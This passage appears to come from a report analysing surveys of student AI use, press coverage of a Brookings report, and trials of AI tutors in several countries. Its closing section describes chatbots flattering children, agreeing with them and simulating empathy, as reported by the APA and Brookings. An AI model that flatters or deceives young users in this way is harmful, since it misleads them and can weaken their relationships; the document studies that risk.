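The choice of measure also affects which children look like heavy users. In the College Board's pooled sample of 2,400 students, frequent use was six percentage points more common among students with high grades than among those with middling grades, and it tended to rise with parents' education. But in Pew's survey, 20% of teenagers in households earning under $30,000 a year did all or most of their schoolwork with a chatbot, compared with 7% in households earning $75,000 or more. In the Common Sense survey of March 2026,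 56% of children who find it hard to stay focused on assignments used AI for schoolwork every week, compared with 45% of other children.

These findings can all be true. A strong student may ask a chatbot about something most evenings and still write every essay themselves, while a struggling student may use one less often but for whole assignments. This is only one possible explanation, because the surveys measured different children in different ways. If it is right, a count of frequent users would mostly include students to whom the Brookings report's concerns apply less.

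### Whether use is growing

RAND provides the best evidence of growth, because it surveyed its youth panel twice in the same year. eSchool News' *Student use of AI for homework rises as concerns grow* (2026) reported that the share of students using AI for homework rose from 48% in May 2025 to 62% in December. MeriTalk puts the sample at 1,214, and a 14-point rise in a sample of that size is much larger than chance would likely produce. The overall figure includes college students, but use among middle school students rose more, from 30% to 46%, according to Education Week (2026).

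Comparisons over a longer period are less reliable. Pew found that 13% of teenagers had used ChatGPT for schoolwork in autumn 2023, and 26% a year later. The Star's *More than half of teens use chatbots for schoolwork, survey finds* (2026) compares the 26% with the newer 54%, an apparent second doubling. Some of that increase comes from a change in the question, which first covered only ChatGPT and later covered any chatbot, including Microsoft's Copilot.

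Adair and colleagues cite Pew's 13% and 26%, then their own 69% for ChatGPT in May 2025, as evidence of steep growth. Pew's next survey makes this hard to believe. In autumn 2025, only 54% of its teenagers had used any chatbot for schoolwork, so the share who had used ChatGPT can't have been higher than that. Pew's sample included some 13-year-olds who were not yet in high school, which accounts for part of the difference. Most of the rest is probably due to the switch from one survey to another.

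### What for, and where

The Common Sense survey of spring 2026 is the most informative about why students use AI, because it separates getting an answer from getting help. Among teenagers who use AI for schoolwork, 63% get answers from it in some way: 35% improve the answer using what they know, 31% rewrite it to sound like themselves, and 25% hand it in as it is. But 77% use it without asking for the answer, such as to brainstorm (45%), check finished work (43%) or get feedback on their own attempt (40%). Since 63 and 77 add up to 140, at least 40% of these students do both, so dividing students into those who cheat and those who learn would be a mistake.

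The 25% who use an answer as it is make up roughly 18% of all teenagers. This figure is self-reported, and students have an obvious reason to understate it. Pew's categories are harder to interpret because, like the principals' "homework help", they don't separate a hint from a copied solution. In its survey, 48% of teenagers had used chatbots to research a topic for school, 43% to solve a maths problem and 35% to edit something they had written.

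Surveys of what students would prefer can also exaggerate what they do. In March 2026, 23% of children said that, given the choice, they would ask a chatbot first for help with schoolwork. When the spring survey asked teenagers what they usually do first when stuck, 10% said they use an AI tool, and another 12% said they search the internet with an AI summary available. The teenagers were older than the children in the March survey, so one would expect more of them to choose AI. But the later question also let them say they try to work the problem out alone, and a quarter did.

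Children who use AI mostly do so on their own devices (78%), though 44% also use a school computer or tablet and 26% a shared family one. Schools have limited control over this. Of the teenagers who use AI for schoolwork, 44% had found a tool blocked on a school network or device, and 59% of those had switched to a personal phone or laptop to use it. In CDT's survey, 31% of students who had personal conversations with AI said they used a device or software their school provided. A figure for "AI use in school" may therefore include private chats, and a figure for use at home may include homework.

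These details support the Brookings claim more strongly than the headline percentages do that wide use is more common than narrow use. Among teenagers who use AI for schoolwork, 68% use general-purpose tools such as ChatGPT or Gemini, and 14% use AI tutors such as Khanmigo, which Khan Academy built for teaching. A teacher's guidance could make some use of general-purpose tools narrow, but only 44% of teenagers said a teacher had ever discussed in class when they should and shouldn't use AI for schoolwork.

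## How news outlets set the verdict against the usage figures

On 30 January 2026 Education Week, an American newspaper for teachers and school leaders, cited two of these surveys alongside the Brookings verdict in an interview with Winthrop. Vilcarino opened with the report's conclusion that AI's risks to students outweigh its benefits. The next paragraph begins "Yet the reality is" and gives CDT's figures for AI use, 85% of teachers and 86% of students. It then gives the College Board's 69% and 54%, though those came from a question about when AI is most helpful.

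Vilcarino uses the word "yet" to present the figures as an objection, which makes the warning about harms seem out of touch, but doesn't explain why widespread use should count against a finding that the use does harm. Three months earlier, in *Rising Use of AI in Schools Comes With Big Downsides for Students*, Vilcarino and Langreo (2025) had used the same two percentages to introduce a list of harms, and there the high use made the harms more worrying.

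The January article also omits the report's qualification "at this point in its trajectory", so the verdict looks more permanent than it does in the report. But Vilcarino writes that people used AI "at some level", which fairly warns readers that the totals include light users.

### What Winthrop told Education Week

Winthrop's answers don't fit this contrast well, because she distinguished between kinds of use. She said students benefit when the power of AI is "held back", and gave the example of textbooks and worksheets that can explain a paragraph in another way. In her account, the harm to thinking comes mostly when "normal, not super motivated students" take shortcuts, often in their homework. She also worried that children who use AI companions outside school may get used to their constant praise and become unable to take criticism from a teacher.

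Vilcarino asked whether teachers were using AI's full potential. Winthrop said that educators in the study were saving a lot of time on administration, but that the transformational benefit would come from things like virtual reality. For example, biology students could put on a headset, look inside a plant during photosynthesis and ask questions about it. Educators reported the time savings, while Winthrop described the headsets only as having "incredible potential".

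Winthrop said that whether schools are adopting AI too quickly depends on the district, and she compared two superintendents. One in Connecticut had the motto "go slow to go fast", meaning that the district should work out what helps and how to limit the risks before it expands its use of AI. Another, in Pennsylvania, was resisting AI and told her, "We're going back to all primary sources." Winthrop called such districts more cautious, but the Connecticut superintendent expects to use more AI eventually, while the one in Pennsylvania seems to want schoolwork in which AI matters less.

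Neither plan depends on how many students in the country have tried AI. In her September 2026 commentary for the Brookings Institution, Winthrop describes a district leader, probably the one from Connecticut, with almost the same motto. The leader's team audited screen time across the district and sorted teachers' approaches into "AI-aware", "AI-assisted" and "AI-resistant". A superintendent can learn more from such an audit than from the 86% figure, because it covers the district's own students and what they do in lessons.

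### How other outlets covered the report

NPR covered the report on 14 January, the day it came out, in a story that Michigan Public and other public stations carried. It also used the CDT survey, but cited the findings on companionship and romance with chatbots rather than the totals for use. Those findings are much closer to the Brookings authors' concerns. NPR kept the word "currently" in the verdict and reported that the damage was "daunting" but "fixable". However, the story opens with the use of AI "to educate children and teens", and readers have to infer from examples, such as a child complaining to a chatbot about having to wash the dishes, that much of the risk arises elsewhere.

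The education news site The 74 published an article with "4 takeaways" from the report, and Piedmont Exedra reprinted the article. It includes no national usage figures, and its fourth takeaway is that it's not too late. It reports the authors' view that adults should neither give in to the harms nor merely contain them.

Fortune's story was the clearest about where children use AI. In *‘Students can’t reason’*, Roytburg (2026) reported that students use it even more outside school than in class, and that the report's authors were optimistic because the risks come from human choices. The story starts with cheating, though, from begging an older sibling for help to pasting a prompt into ChatGPT. Winthrop (2026), in *How to Rein in the Bad of AI*, calls the focus on cheating a distraction from the real concerns, but Roytburg moves on quickly to the damage to thinking, which the report treats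 as the deeper problem.

Local outlets asked nearby educators about the verdict. Yanes (2026) did so on Long Island for Newsday in *AI in schools*, on the same day as the Education Week interview. Jared Bloom, the superintendent in Franklin Square, described a program called Amira, in which children practise reading with a "reading pal" after a teacher has taught them. That is close to narrow use. But Bloom said that many families "don’t realize the access that their kids have outside of school", and Yanes cites the Brookings report's figure that 91% of Americans aged 13 to 17 used AI in their personal lives in 2025.

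FOX 13's *New report on student AI use finds more risks than benefits* quoted the president of the Hillsborough teachers' union in Tampa, who said that, from what teachers hear, "kids are using it for all their homework and assignments". This is hearsay, and the surveys suggest it is an exaggeration. The school board had adopted an AI policy the year before, but administrators were still working on the guide to implementing it. FOX 13 pointed out that students could meanwhile keep using AI for schoolwork outside school.

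| Coverage | Figures beside the verdict | Risk outside school | Chance to repair the damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vilcarino, Education Week | 85% and 86% using AI; 69% and 54% for two purposes | clear, from Winthrop's answers | not stated |
| NPR | companionship and romance | only through examples | "fixable" |
| Piedmont Exedra, The 74's story | no national usage figures | only in passing | "fixable" |
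| Roytburg, Fortune | daily time some teenagers spend with chatbots | clear | authors optimistic |
| Newsday | 91% using AI in personal life | clear | still time |
| FOX 13 | none | clear for schoolwork | lists 12 "solutions" |

Education Week was the only one of these six to report overall usage alongside the verdict, and the only one to omit the authors' belief that there is still time to act. A reader who learns that AI does harm and that nearly everyone uses it, but not that the harm can be repaired, could easily conclude that the warning came too late.

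The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Most students use AI* covers the College Board's research without mentioning Brookings, so it has no verdict to set against the finding that 84% of high school students use generative AI for schoolwork. It focuses instead on the lack of guidance. The College Board's Jessica Howell told the newspaper that "AI use is outpacing guidance". Georgia's districts were at very different stages. Gwinnett County had an AI-themed high school, while DeKalb County was still updating its policies.

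### Does high use make the verdict impractical?

Readers would most naturally take "Yet the reality is" to mean that the verdict is impractical because AI is already everywhere. But widespread use makes the verdict impractical only if acting on it means getting children to stop using AI, or if people can't change a habit once it has spread.

The report doesn't ask children to stop using AI, and its recommendation of AI that teaches instead of telling assumes that they will continue. But a common habit need not be permanent. Phones are common among teenagers, yet states and cities have restricted them in schools, as Winthrop notes in her commentary for the Brookings Institution. Utah's limits on AI and New York City's moratorium still let teachers use it for much of their work, and both exempt computer science courses and assistive technology. These measures show that school systems can act,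 but they are too recent to show how well students comply.

The objection applies more strongly at home, where school policies have little effect. Parents and technology companies have more control there, which is one reason the report also addresses recommendations to them.

Timothy Eagen, the superintendent in Kings Park, told Newsday that the shift in technology "has happened" and that schools fail students if they don't expose them to it. This is a better argument than inevitability, but it assumes that students lack exposure, and high use is evidence against that. If 86% of high school students have already used AI, most of them need help judging it more than they need an introduction. Eagen's district does teach some judgement, including how to interpret pictures that may have been manipulated with AI, and teachers can give that lesson without giving every child a chatbot.

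A verdict could be correct even if it were impractical. If a test found lead in a town's water, the fact that everyone drank it would give the town no reason to doubt the test and more reason to act quickly.

### Does it make the verdict urgent?

The Brookings report seems to favor this reading, in which more children using AI would mean more children at risk. In a passage that Newsday quotes, the report warns that "[w]ithout immediate intervention" students may come to "trade deep understanding for surface efficiency".

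But unlike people who drink from the same tap, children who use AI differ in how much harm they are exposed to. The argument depends on the unstated premise that the children in the total use AI in the ways the report considers risky. This is doubtful for the 86%, which includes students who used AI only once. Pew's finding that 10% of teenagers do all or most of their schoolwork with a chatbot's help is a better basis for urgency. That share is much smaller but still represents a very large number of children.

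The case for urgency also depends on action working better now than later. Brookings gives one reason to expect this, which is that uses of AI in education "have not yet become entrenched" and can still be shaped. This is plausible, because it's easier to write a homework policy before teachers have rebuilt their courses around a chatbot. But the way people usually quote the CDT figures weakens the argument. If 86% of students really depended on AI for schoolwork, the practice would already be fairly entrenched and the opportunity might be mostly gone. The lower figure supports acting now better, because only 50% used AI for school at all, some of them rarely, which suggests that more of the opportunity remains.

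The case for urgency is good, but it rests on the smaller group of heavy users and on the timing argument, and the Education Week contrast includes neither. The case also doesn't establish what a school should do. Where the evidence is thin, a school that wants to act quickly would do well to start with changes it can reverse, such as having students write first drafts in class for a term.

### Or do the figures mostly measure something else?

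The verdict does depend on distinctions that the totals ignore, as this reading requires. The authors object mainly to children's wide use of AI. CDT's figure for teachers covers adults, whose most common use was developing curriculum and content, which is close to the time savings that the report lists among AI's benefits. A teacher who plans a lesson with AI therefore does not contradict the verdict. The 86% figure for students combines uses that the authors would welcome with uses that they fear, and nobody can separate the two from the total alone.

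The total also obscures the difference between children's use of AI at school and outside it. The steering committee member was describing the same children in both settings when he or she remarked that students were not regularly using AI, "but our kids are". CDT's separate figures for school and personal use also suggest this difference. In the October article by Vilcarino and Langreo, Robbie Torney of Common Sense Media described "a little bit of a slower uptake" of AI in uses that schools officially approve. Winthrop told the Center for Humane Technology that children's use in the classroom is "really mixed", but that they use AI a lot outside it.

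However, the remark is too simple a description of American teenagers. Half of high school students is a sizable share, and homework fits both halves of the remark, since a child who asks a chatbot for an essay at home is doing schoolwork there. A slide by Burns and colleagues shows that ChatGPT use falls in summer, which suggests that much of it is for school even when it happens elsewhere. The committee member may also have been thinking of a country where few schools provide AI.

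This reading is the best of the three, as long as it isn't used as a reason to ignore the figures. They show that most American teenagers can easily get access to AI, and the report's argument depends on that. The same slides list high use in several countries before the verdict: 94% of Australians aged 14 to 17 had used generative AI, and 95% of South Koreans aged 13 to 19 had used ChatGPT. The authors already knew that use was high when they judged the risks to be greater, so the figures aren't new evidence against their judgment.

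In August 2026, Langreo and Baker reported in Education Week on what teenagers in the Britebound survey use AI for in their schoolwork. The most common use was finding answers to homework problems (61%), ahead of having it explain difficult concepts (51%) and well ahead of drafting papers (24%). These figures bear on the verdict more directly because they concern the behaviour Winthrop was describing, though someone looking up an answer may still be learning.

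### How the figures changed in retelling

MeriTalk SLG, which covers technology in state and local government, reported the CDT survey accurately. It said that 85% of teachers used AI in the classroom and that 50% of students used AI for school, which is the right student figure for a statement about school use.

The larger figure reached the US Senate in a different form. Erin Mote, chief executive and co-founder of InnovateEDU, a non-profit that promotes innovation in education, submitted written testimony on 16 June 2026 to the Subcommittee on Education and the American Family for a hearing on schools and AI. Her testimony cited CDT as finding that about 85% of teachers and 86% of students were "actively utilizing" generative AI "in their schoolwork" (Mote, 2026).

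CDT asked about AI of any kind and counted students who had used it even once in the year, so its 86% figure does not show that students were "actively utilizing" generative AI. Most importantly, the 86% included personal use, and Mote attributed all of it to schoolwork, which overstated the share of students using AI for school by 36 points. CDT also surveyed only students in grades 9 to 12, a limit the testimony omits although it covers schooling from kindergarten onwards.

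The mistake is easy to make, since CDT's own newsletter had blurred the same distinction. Other numbers have changed in similar ways:

- GovTech reported that 56% of students feel less connected to their teachers when using AI and that 52% would rather work with AI than with a teacher. In the report by Laird and colleagues, those percentages apply to students whose schools use AI in many ways. For all students they are 50% and 38%.
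- College Board's *High School Student Use of AI Is Surging* gives the 84% correctly, then refers to "nearly all students" two paragraphs later.
- Newsday wrote that the Brookings authors interviewed more than 500 people. Winthrop wrote the same in her essay, although the study's own breakdown has only 226 interviews.

The altered figure weakened Mote's case. She calls AI an "arrival technology", which reached schools through people's personal habits and bypassed the officials who normally choose and test classroom software. CDT's actual results, with personal use well ahead of school use, support this better than a figure that attributes all use to schoolwork. They also show a limit to her proposals, many of which concern how schools buy software. Stricter purchasing could improve the tools schools provide, but it would do little for the third of students who had used AI only in their own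 time.

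## Cognitive offloading and the evidence on learning

Whether AI helps or harms learning depends largely on what students have it do. The main concern in the Brookings report is cognitive offloading, in which students let a tool do their thinking. But students can also get help from the same tool while still doing the work themselves.

Suppose the homework is to find where the lines y = 2x + 1 and y = 7 − x cross. One student pastes the question into a chatbot and copies down the answer, (2, 5). Another sets the two expressions equal, reaches 3x + 1 = 7, and then writes 3x = 8. This student asks the chatbot what went wrong, and it asks how to get rid of the 1. The student subtracts instead of adding, finds that x is 2, and works out y. Both students hand in the same correct answer, so the teacher can't tell from the homework that only one of them has practised solving an equation.

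Offloading harms learning when the tool does the part of the task that the student is there to learn. The report mentions calculators and keyboards as earlier examples of offloading, according to GBH. A student solving an equation loses nothing by using a calculator to divide 6 by 3, since the lesson is about equations, but an eight-year-old who is learning division misses the practice the exercise is meant to provide.

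### The report's causal chain

In its commentary on the report, Brookings describes how using chatbots as a shortcut could lead to lasting damage. A chatbot gives answers easily, and those answers earn good grades. Many students already treat school as a series of assignments to complete, so they have good reason to keep using it. They practice less and learn little. A student who knows little about a subject is less able to notice when the chatbot is wrong. GBH calls this a "doom loop", because a student who has learned less needs the chatbot more next time.

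The evidence for these steps varies a good deal:

| Step | Main evidence |
|---|---|
| Easy answers and good grades reward shortcuts | testimony, plus experiments in which AI raised practice or homework scores |
| Students practise less | testimony, and a study of Chinese students that was not an experiment |
| Knowledge stays thin | experiments, many of them in mathematics, with mixed results |
| Errors go unnoticed | mostly reasoning about what a beginner is able to check |

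"It's easy," one student told the Brookings researchers. "You don't need to (use) your brain." Some experiments have tested this claim, but on adults. *The Effects of Access to a Course-Integrated AI Tutor on Student Performance*, by Liu, Sweet and colleagues, cites two of them. Stadler and colleagues found in 2024 that help from a language model reduced mental effort and made scientific inquiry shallower. In 2025, Kosmyna and colleagues found that brain activity differed between people who wrote essays with AI and those who wrote without it. A difference in brain activity during an essay doesn't show that the writer has lost any ability, and neither study can show what happens to children who are still developing that ability.

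None of this tests whether offloading damages a child's capacity to learn, because a child can learn less about one topic without becoming worse at learning. To test for that damage, researchers would have to follow children for years and then see how well they learned something new without AI. The longest of the trials below lasted two school years and measured mathematics scores.

### Better practice scores, worse exams

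The clearest evidence that easy answers can hinder learning comes from a high school in Turkey. *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) compared three ways of practising mathematics. Nearly 1,000 students in grades 9 to 11, in about fifty classrooms, took part in autumn 2023, and the experiment took four 90-minute sessions, according to PsyPost. Some students practised with GPT Base, a chatbot that ran on OpenAI's GPT-4 and worked much like ordinary ChatGPT. Others practised with GPT Tutor, which used the same model but gave hints instead of answers. The rest had no AI. All the students then took an exam without it.

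KQED reports that students with the ordinary chatbot solved 48% more practice problems correctly than those without AI, but scored 17% lower on the exam. These differences are relative, so if the students without AI averaged 60 out of 100 on the exam, the chatbot users would have averaged about 50. Students with the tutor version solved 127% more practice problems than those without AI, but did no better or worse on the exam.

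So the hints prevented the harm but produced no benefit, at least on this exam. A school that judged the tutor by its practice scores would have thought it very successful. Students who used AI, even the high achievers, also overestimated how much they had learned, according to Knowledge at Wharton. This matters for the causal chain because a student who believes the topic is finished won't go back and practise it.

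The experiment covered one subject in one school, and the exam tested the topics the students had just practised. GPT-4 is also long out of date. Newer models make fewer mistakes in school mathematics, but this could make the problem worse. *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, an earlier version of the paper, attributes the loss to students who successfully used the chatbot as a "crutch", and a more reliable chatbot is easier to use that way. The experiment first appeared in July 2024, in time for the Brookings researchers to consider it, but the 2026 trials came out after their report.

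*Supporting or Replacing Students' Reasoning?* (2026) tested AI support in a course on mathematical proof. The researchers randomly chose 75 students to get the support early and 78 to get it later. Early access raised homework scores by 2.56 points. On a midterm without AI, the early group scored an estimated 2.47 points lower, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 5.60 points lower to 0.66 higher, so the trial can't distinguish a small loss from no effect. The higher homework scores were not a sign of better learning.

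A much larger study in China found the same split. Straight Arrow's *Is AI helping students learn* reports that AI use among the secondary students rose from almost nothing to about 80% over about three years, while homework scores rose by 18% and scores on in-class exams without AI fell by 20%. According to a summary by the design company ZURB, apparently of the same study, the time students spent on homework fell from 64 minutes to 45. If that's right, it is the most direct evidence available that students practise less. But nobody assigned these students to use AI, so some may have turned to it because they were already falling behind, and their exam scores might have dropped anyway.

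### Sierra Leone: lessons with Gemini

The most encouraging of the large 2026 school trials took place in Sierra Leone. Google DeepMind led the research, and Fab AI, an organisation that works on technology for the children who are learning least, led the evaluation. *Teaching with Gemini* (2026) reports that the trial involved 1,763 students aged 13 or over in 12 government-supported schools. The researchers randomly assigned half of the 48 mathematics classes to use Guided Learning, a feature of Google's Gemini that coaches students through problems, while the other half continued with their usual lessons.

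Teachers in the Gemini classes used Gemini in two of their four weekly mathematics periods for eight weeks, a planned total of 12 hours. They set the goals and wrote the opening prompts. After an introduction from the teacher, students worked in pairs on a shared device, one typing and the other taking notes. The whole class then discussed what they had found. Teachers in both groups had attended the same day of training before they knew which classes would get Gemini.

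The Gemini classes gained 0.26 standard deviations more than the others on a mathematics test, enough to move a student from the middle of the group to the 60th percentile. The confidence interval is wide, from 0.03 to 0.49, so the true effect could be trivial or very large.

Google has an interest in the result, and its charitable arm, Google.org, supported the work along with the Gates Foundation. But Oxford MeasurEd, an outside consultancy, wrote and scored the tests without knowing which classes had used Gemini. The bigger problem is identifying what caused the gain, because the Gemini classes also got tablets or computers, worked in pairs and followed a new lesson structure, and each school had a monitor who charged the devices and fixed technical problems. The researchers accept this and say the teachers' contribution was as essential as Gemini's. A school that bought only the software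 would have little reason to expect the same result.

Students who were already good at mathematics gained the most. The effect grew by 0.195 for each additional standard deviation in a student's starting score. If the effect for an average student is 0.26, a student one standard deviation above average would gain about 0.45, and a student one standard deviation below would gain only about 0.06. Gemini therefore probably widened the gap between stronger and weaker students, which is one of the risks Brookings lists. The researchers suspect that low motivation and weak reading and digital skills hold some students back.

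The conversations showed little sign of offloading. Those in which students mainly wanted direct answers made up 5% of the total by volume, and only 2% of Gemini's messages gave a direct solution. However, students had a partner beside them and a teacher walking round the room, and they may behave differently when using the same software alone.

### Tennessee: a tutor that students ignored

Oreopoulos and Low (2026), in *One Click Away*, tested the effect of simply making an AI tutor available to students. Philip Oreopoulos is an economist at the University of Toronto, and Nina Low works for the consultancy Charles River Associates. Over two school years they studied 18 middle schools in Hamilton County, Tennessee, where students behind in mathematics attend a daily remedial session. Within each school, they randomly chose one or two of the three grades to spend those sessions on Khan Academy,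 a website of lessons and exercises, with its AI tutor Khanmigo. Khanmigo asks guiding questions and does not give answers.

The comparison group was the other grades, which had their usual remedial sessions. In most of the schools, these sessions already included some mathematics software without an AI tutor. The outcome measure was the MAP test, which the district gives all its students each term.

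Students in the chosen grades gained about 0.06 to 0.08 standard deviations more over a school year, enough to move an average student up two or three percentile points. The gain was close to zero in the first year and larger in the second, when students practised more. Oreopoulos and Low estimate an effect of 0.14 for students who took part for the whole second year. Sal Khan, who founded Khan Academy, prefers that number in *What I found compelling in a new randomized trial of Khan Academy*. He says the organisation did not design or run the study, although it supplied the usage data. The 0.14 is a fair estimate of what full participation might achieve, but a district deciding whether to buy the program should expect a gain nearer 0.06 to 0.08, because students move in and out of remedial sessions.

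AI may have contributed little even to the smaller gain. Each hour of practice raised scores by about as much as earlier research had found for Khan Academy without Khanmigo. Message records from the second year also show that students used the tutor little. Although 96% tried it at least once, the median student sent it a message in only 17% of the exercise sessions in which they made a mistake. Of the messages sent during exercises, 39% were bare answers to Khanmigo's own questions, 24% were clicks on suggested prompts, and 9% were off-task, including requests for jokes and raps. Only 14.5% contained a mathematical question or a step of reasoning. Khan Academy made the tutor open automatically in January 2026, with no detectable effect on how often students used it.

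Oreopoulos told Chalkbeat the problem is that most students don't use AI as they would a good tutor. LA School Report describes a Stanford study in which students were supposed to complete two 30-minute sessions with an AI tutoring program, but spent about two minutes a week on it in one district and five in another.

Generative AI can apparently teach students who do engage with it. In *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025), Google and the mathematics platform Eedi report a trial with 165 students in five British secondary schools. A chat opened when a student's answer revealed a misunderstanding, and a human tutor checked each message the AI drafted. Students did at least as well with these messages as with human tutors alone. *StudentBench* (2026) found equal gains from AI and human tutoring among people preparing for the GRE, an entrance exam for graduate school.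 In both studies, learners received tutoring whether or not they would have asked for help.

Burns, the Brookings report's lead author, wrote in *What the research shows about generative AI in tutoring* (2026) that AI tutoring can help students if developers build in safeguards. Khanmigo had the main safeguard, which is withholding answers. The Tennessee results suggest that a tool can prevent offloading and still teach very little, because students who can't get answers from it may not use it.

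### Maryland: lower grades in courses with an AI assistant

The University of Maryland trial produced the most alarming number and is the hardest to interpret. Barshay (2026) reports in *Same researcher, opposite results* that Jennifer King Rice, the university's provost, asked Jing Liu to test an AI study assistant before the university offered it to all 40,000 students. In autumn 2025, in a trial involving 2,379 undergraduates, Liu's team randomly assigned 15 of 30 instructors to add the assistant to their courses, while the other 15 taught the same or similar courses without it. Rice co-wrote the paper, so the university was evaluating its own product, though the result was unfavorable.

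Liu and colleagues compared sections of the same course and found that final grades were 0.37 standard deviations lower where students had access to the assistant. A drop of that size would move a student from the middle of the class to about the 36th percentile. Across all the courses, the estimated drop was 0.29 standard deviations, with weaker statistical support. Participation in online coursework such as quizzes and discussions fell by 0.90 standard deviations. First-generation students' grades fell more than twice as much as other students' grades.

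However, only about 15% of the students with access used the assistant, and about 40% of those had just one session. Bartanen (2026), in *AI tutoring lowers student performance and engagement. Or does it?*, quotes these figures from the paper and argues that such a large effect from so little use is not believable. Arithmetic supports this objection. If the whole drop in grades came from the 15% who used the assistant, their grades would have fallen by about 2.5 standard deviations on average, enough to take a middling student to the bottom 1% of the class.

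The effect could have reached students in other ways. Some may have taken the assistant's presence as permission to use ChatGPT, which was available to both groups. Instructors who had an assistant may also have changed their teaching. If they set fewer online quizzes, for example, recorded participation would have fallen even if students behaved the same. The result could also be due to chance, because instructors awarded the grades that the trial measured, and with only 15 instructors in each group, a few strict markers could make a noticeable difference. The Turkish pattern is also missing, since homework scores did not rise. If students were offloading their work onto this assistant, their homework would probably at least have looked better.

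*Maryland AI Research Raised More Questions Than Answers* (Palmer, 2026) reports that the university is still holding off on a wider release. That seems sensible, given how few students wanted to use the assistant. But the trial is poor evidence that AI tutors lower grades, and its subjects were undergraduates, who are older than the students the Brookings report covers.

### Does narrow use explain the results?

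Brookings expects the benefits of AI to come mostly from narrow use. Sorted by the three conditions for narrow use, the trials only partly fit:

| Trial | Set task | Vetted content | Joined to teaching | Effect on scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turkey, ordinary chatbot | yes | no | used in class | 17% lower |
| Turkey, tutor version | yes | partly | used in class | none |
| Sierra Leone | yes | no | closely | 0.26 SD higher |
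| Tennessee | yes | yes | in supervised sessions | 0.06–0.08 SD higher |
| Maryland | no | yes | rarely | 0.37 SD lower |

Vetted content doesn't seem to make much difference. Gemini, a general model, did well in Sierra Leone, while the Maryland assistant drew on materials the instructors had chosen. The two Turkish groups are the most informative comparison because they practised the same mathematics in the same school and differed mainly in whether the chatbot would give the answer. The ordinary chatbot did harm even though students used it in class for a set task, which is much closer to narrow use than a teenager's use of it for homework at home.

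Teaching seems to matter more, as some other trials also suggest. In *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (2026), instructors designed their own uses of AI, and their students gained 0.32 standard deviations on exams that AI could not help with. *Evaluating AI Tutoring at the Speed of Innovation* (2026) found a similar gain, 0.33, for British teenagers who revised science with an AI tutor instead of in their usual way. But nearly a third of those students did not take the final test, and more dropped out of the comparison group, which could have biased the result in either direction.

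Barshay also describes a study of Goblins, an AI mathematics tool, among 6,000 middle school students in Arizona, whose teachers chose the problems. Those who solved at least two problems a week scored 0.11 standard deviations higher than similar students who used it less. The study was not an experiment, and more motivated students may have done more problems. Accelerate, the non-profit that commissioned it, equates 0.11 to three additional months of learning. The researchers in Sierra Leone equate their gain, a little over twice as large, to between 1.2 and 1.7 years of learning, because they used a benchmark for poorer countries, where students typically progress more slowly. Comparing AI tools by months of learning can therefore be misleading.

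The Maryland result is a hard case for the distinction, but it provides very little evidence about either kind of use, because most of the students never opened the assistant. The assistant sounds narrow, since it was built into each course and used the instructor's own materials. However, only two instructors ended the term with it in tutor mode, while the rest left it giving direct answers, and few built it into their teaching. Low usage is a better defense of the distinction than these facts, because relying on them would mean reclassifying the use only after a bad result.

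Teachers' own use of AI creates a different problem for the distinction, because students can be worse off even when they don't use the tool themselves. Lesson planning is one of the narrowest uses of AI. Yet *Teachers save time with AI. Their students may pay the price* (Barshay, 2026) describes a randomised trial suggesting that AI-assisted teaching could undermine learning. Students in the trial also found the classes less interesting, enjoyable and important.

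Fairly open use of AI has also helped students in some experiments. In *AI tutoring enhances student learning without crowding out reading effort*, Fischer, Rau and Rilke gave some university students an AI tutor from the start of a study session and made others read on their own first. The students with unrestricted access scored 0.21 standard deviations higher, although the report's reasoning implies that those who read first should have learned more. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, Contractor and Reyes (2026) let some undergraduates use ordinary AI tools while they learned about an unfamiliar topic and wrote an essay on it. On tests without AI, these students scored roughly a quarter of a standard deviation higher than those who had worked alone. Some of that difference may not reflect learning, since students with AI were also more likely to break the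 rules on the first test.

Contractor and Reyes also combined 14 other experiments and found an average gain of 0.19 standard deviations from AI. This is evidence against the view that AI generally makes students learn less, though an average across such different tools and students is a poor guide to the effect in any one classroom.

Incentives may explain part of the disagreement. Students in the experiment by Fischer and colleagues would be rewarded for good scores on a test they had to take without the tutor, so they had a reason to understand its answers. Homework often gives students the opposite incentive, because the grade depends on the finished work and the exam may be weeks away. If this is right, the same chatbot could help a student revise for a test but replace the student's own thinking on homework.

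## Trust, companionship and the evidence on relationships

Good exam results wouldn't settle whether AI is good for children, because the Brookings report also argues that it damages their relationships. That argument contains three claims, and each needs its own evidence:

- Flattering companions leave children unused to criticism.
- Time with AI replaces time with other people.
- Teachers and students stop believing that each other's work is their own.

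Each of these could be true without the others. A child who talks to a flattering companion for ten minutes a day might come to resent criticism but see friends as often as before. A blunt chatbot could still take up all of a child's evenings. And a student who has never used a chatbot can still lose a teacher's trust if classmates hand in suspiciously good essays.

### Flattery and criticism

Sycophancy is a chatbot's tendency to agree with and flatter its user. If a child complains about having to wash the dishes, a sycophantic chatbot sympathises, while a brother or sister might point out who washed them yesterday. Winthrop worries that a child who gets used to the sympathy will take a teacher's corrections badly.

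In *Examining the Harm of AI Chatbots*, Prinstein (2025), chief of psychology at the American Psychological Association (APA), told a US Senate subcommittee why teenagers are a particular concern. The parts of the brain that drive the craving for attention and praise mature quickly at puberty, but the part that controls impulses isn't fully mature until the mid-twenties. Small disagreements also teach empathy and compromise, and teenagers don't have them with a companion that always agrees. Prinstein describes a cycle in which teenagers who find people difficult retreat to a chatbot, get less practice with people, and then find them harder still.

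Flattery from a chatbot matters more when children don't think of the chatbot as software. People readily attribute human qualities to anything that talks, and the design of many chatbots encourages this. According to Fortune, the Brookings report uses the term "banal deception" for chatbots' use of words like "I" and "me" to simulate empathy. In a cruder example from Prinstein, a chatbot may tell a teenager to wait because its parents are calling it to dinner.

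The APA issued a health advisory on AI and adolescents on 3 June 2025. *How AI Can Impact Adolescent Well-Being* (Gallagher, 2025) quotes its warning that adolescents may struggle to tell a chatbot's "simulated empathy" from real understanding, and so are likely to have "heightened trust in" characters that pose as friends or mentors. Brookings quotes another warning, that companions designed to manipulate "may displace or interfere with" healthy relationships between real people.

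The word "may" is important there because the APA was warning about what could happen and did not claim to have measured it. UNC School of Education's *Espelage joins APA advisory panel on report calling for guardrails* (2025) reports that the advisory called AI's effects on adolescents "nuanced and complex". Kaminske's *AI and Adolescent Well-Being* reports that the APA also asked for long-term studies that could identify causes. The advisory is still a good reason for caution.

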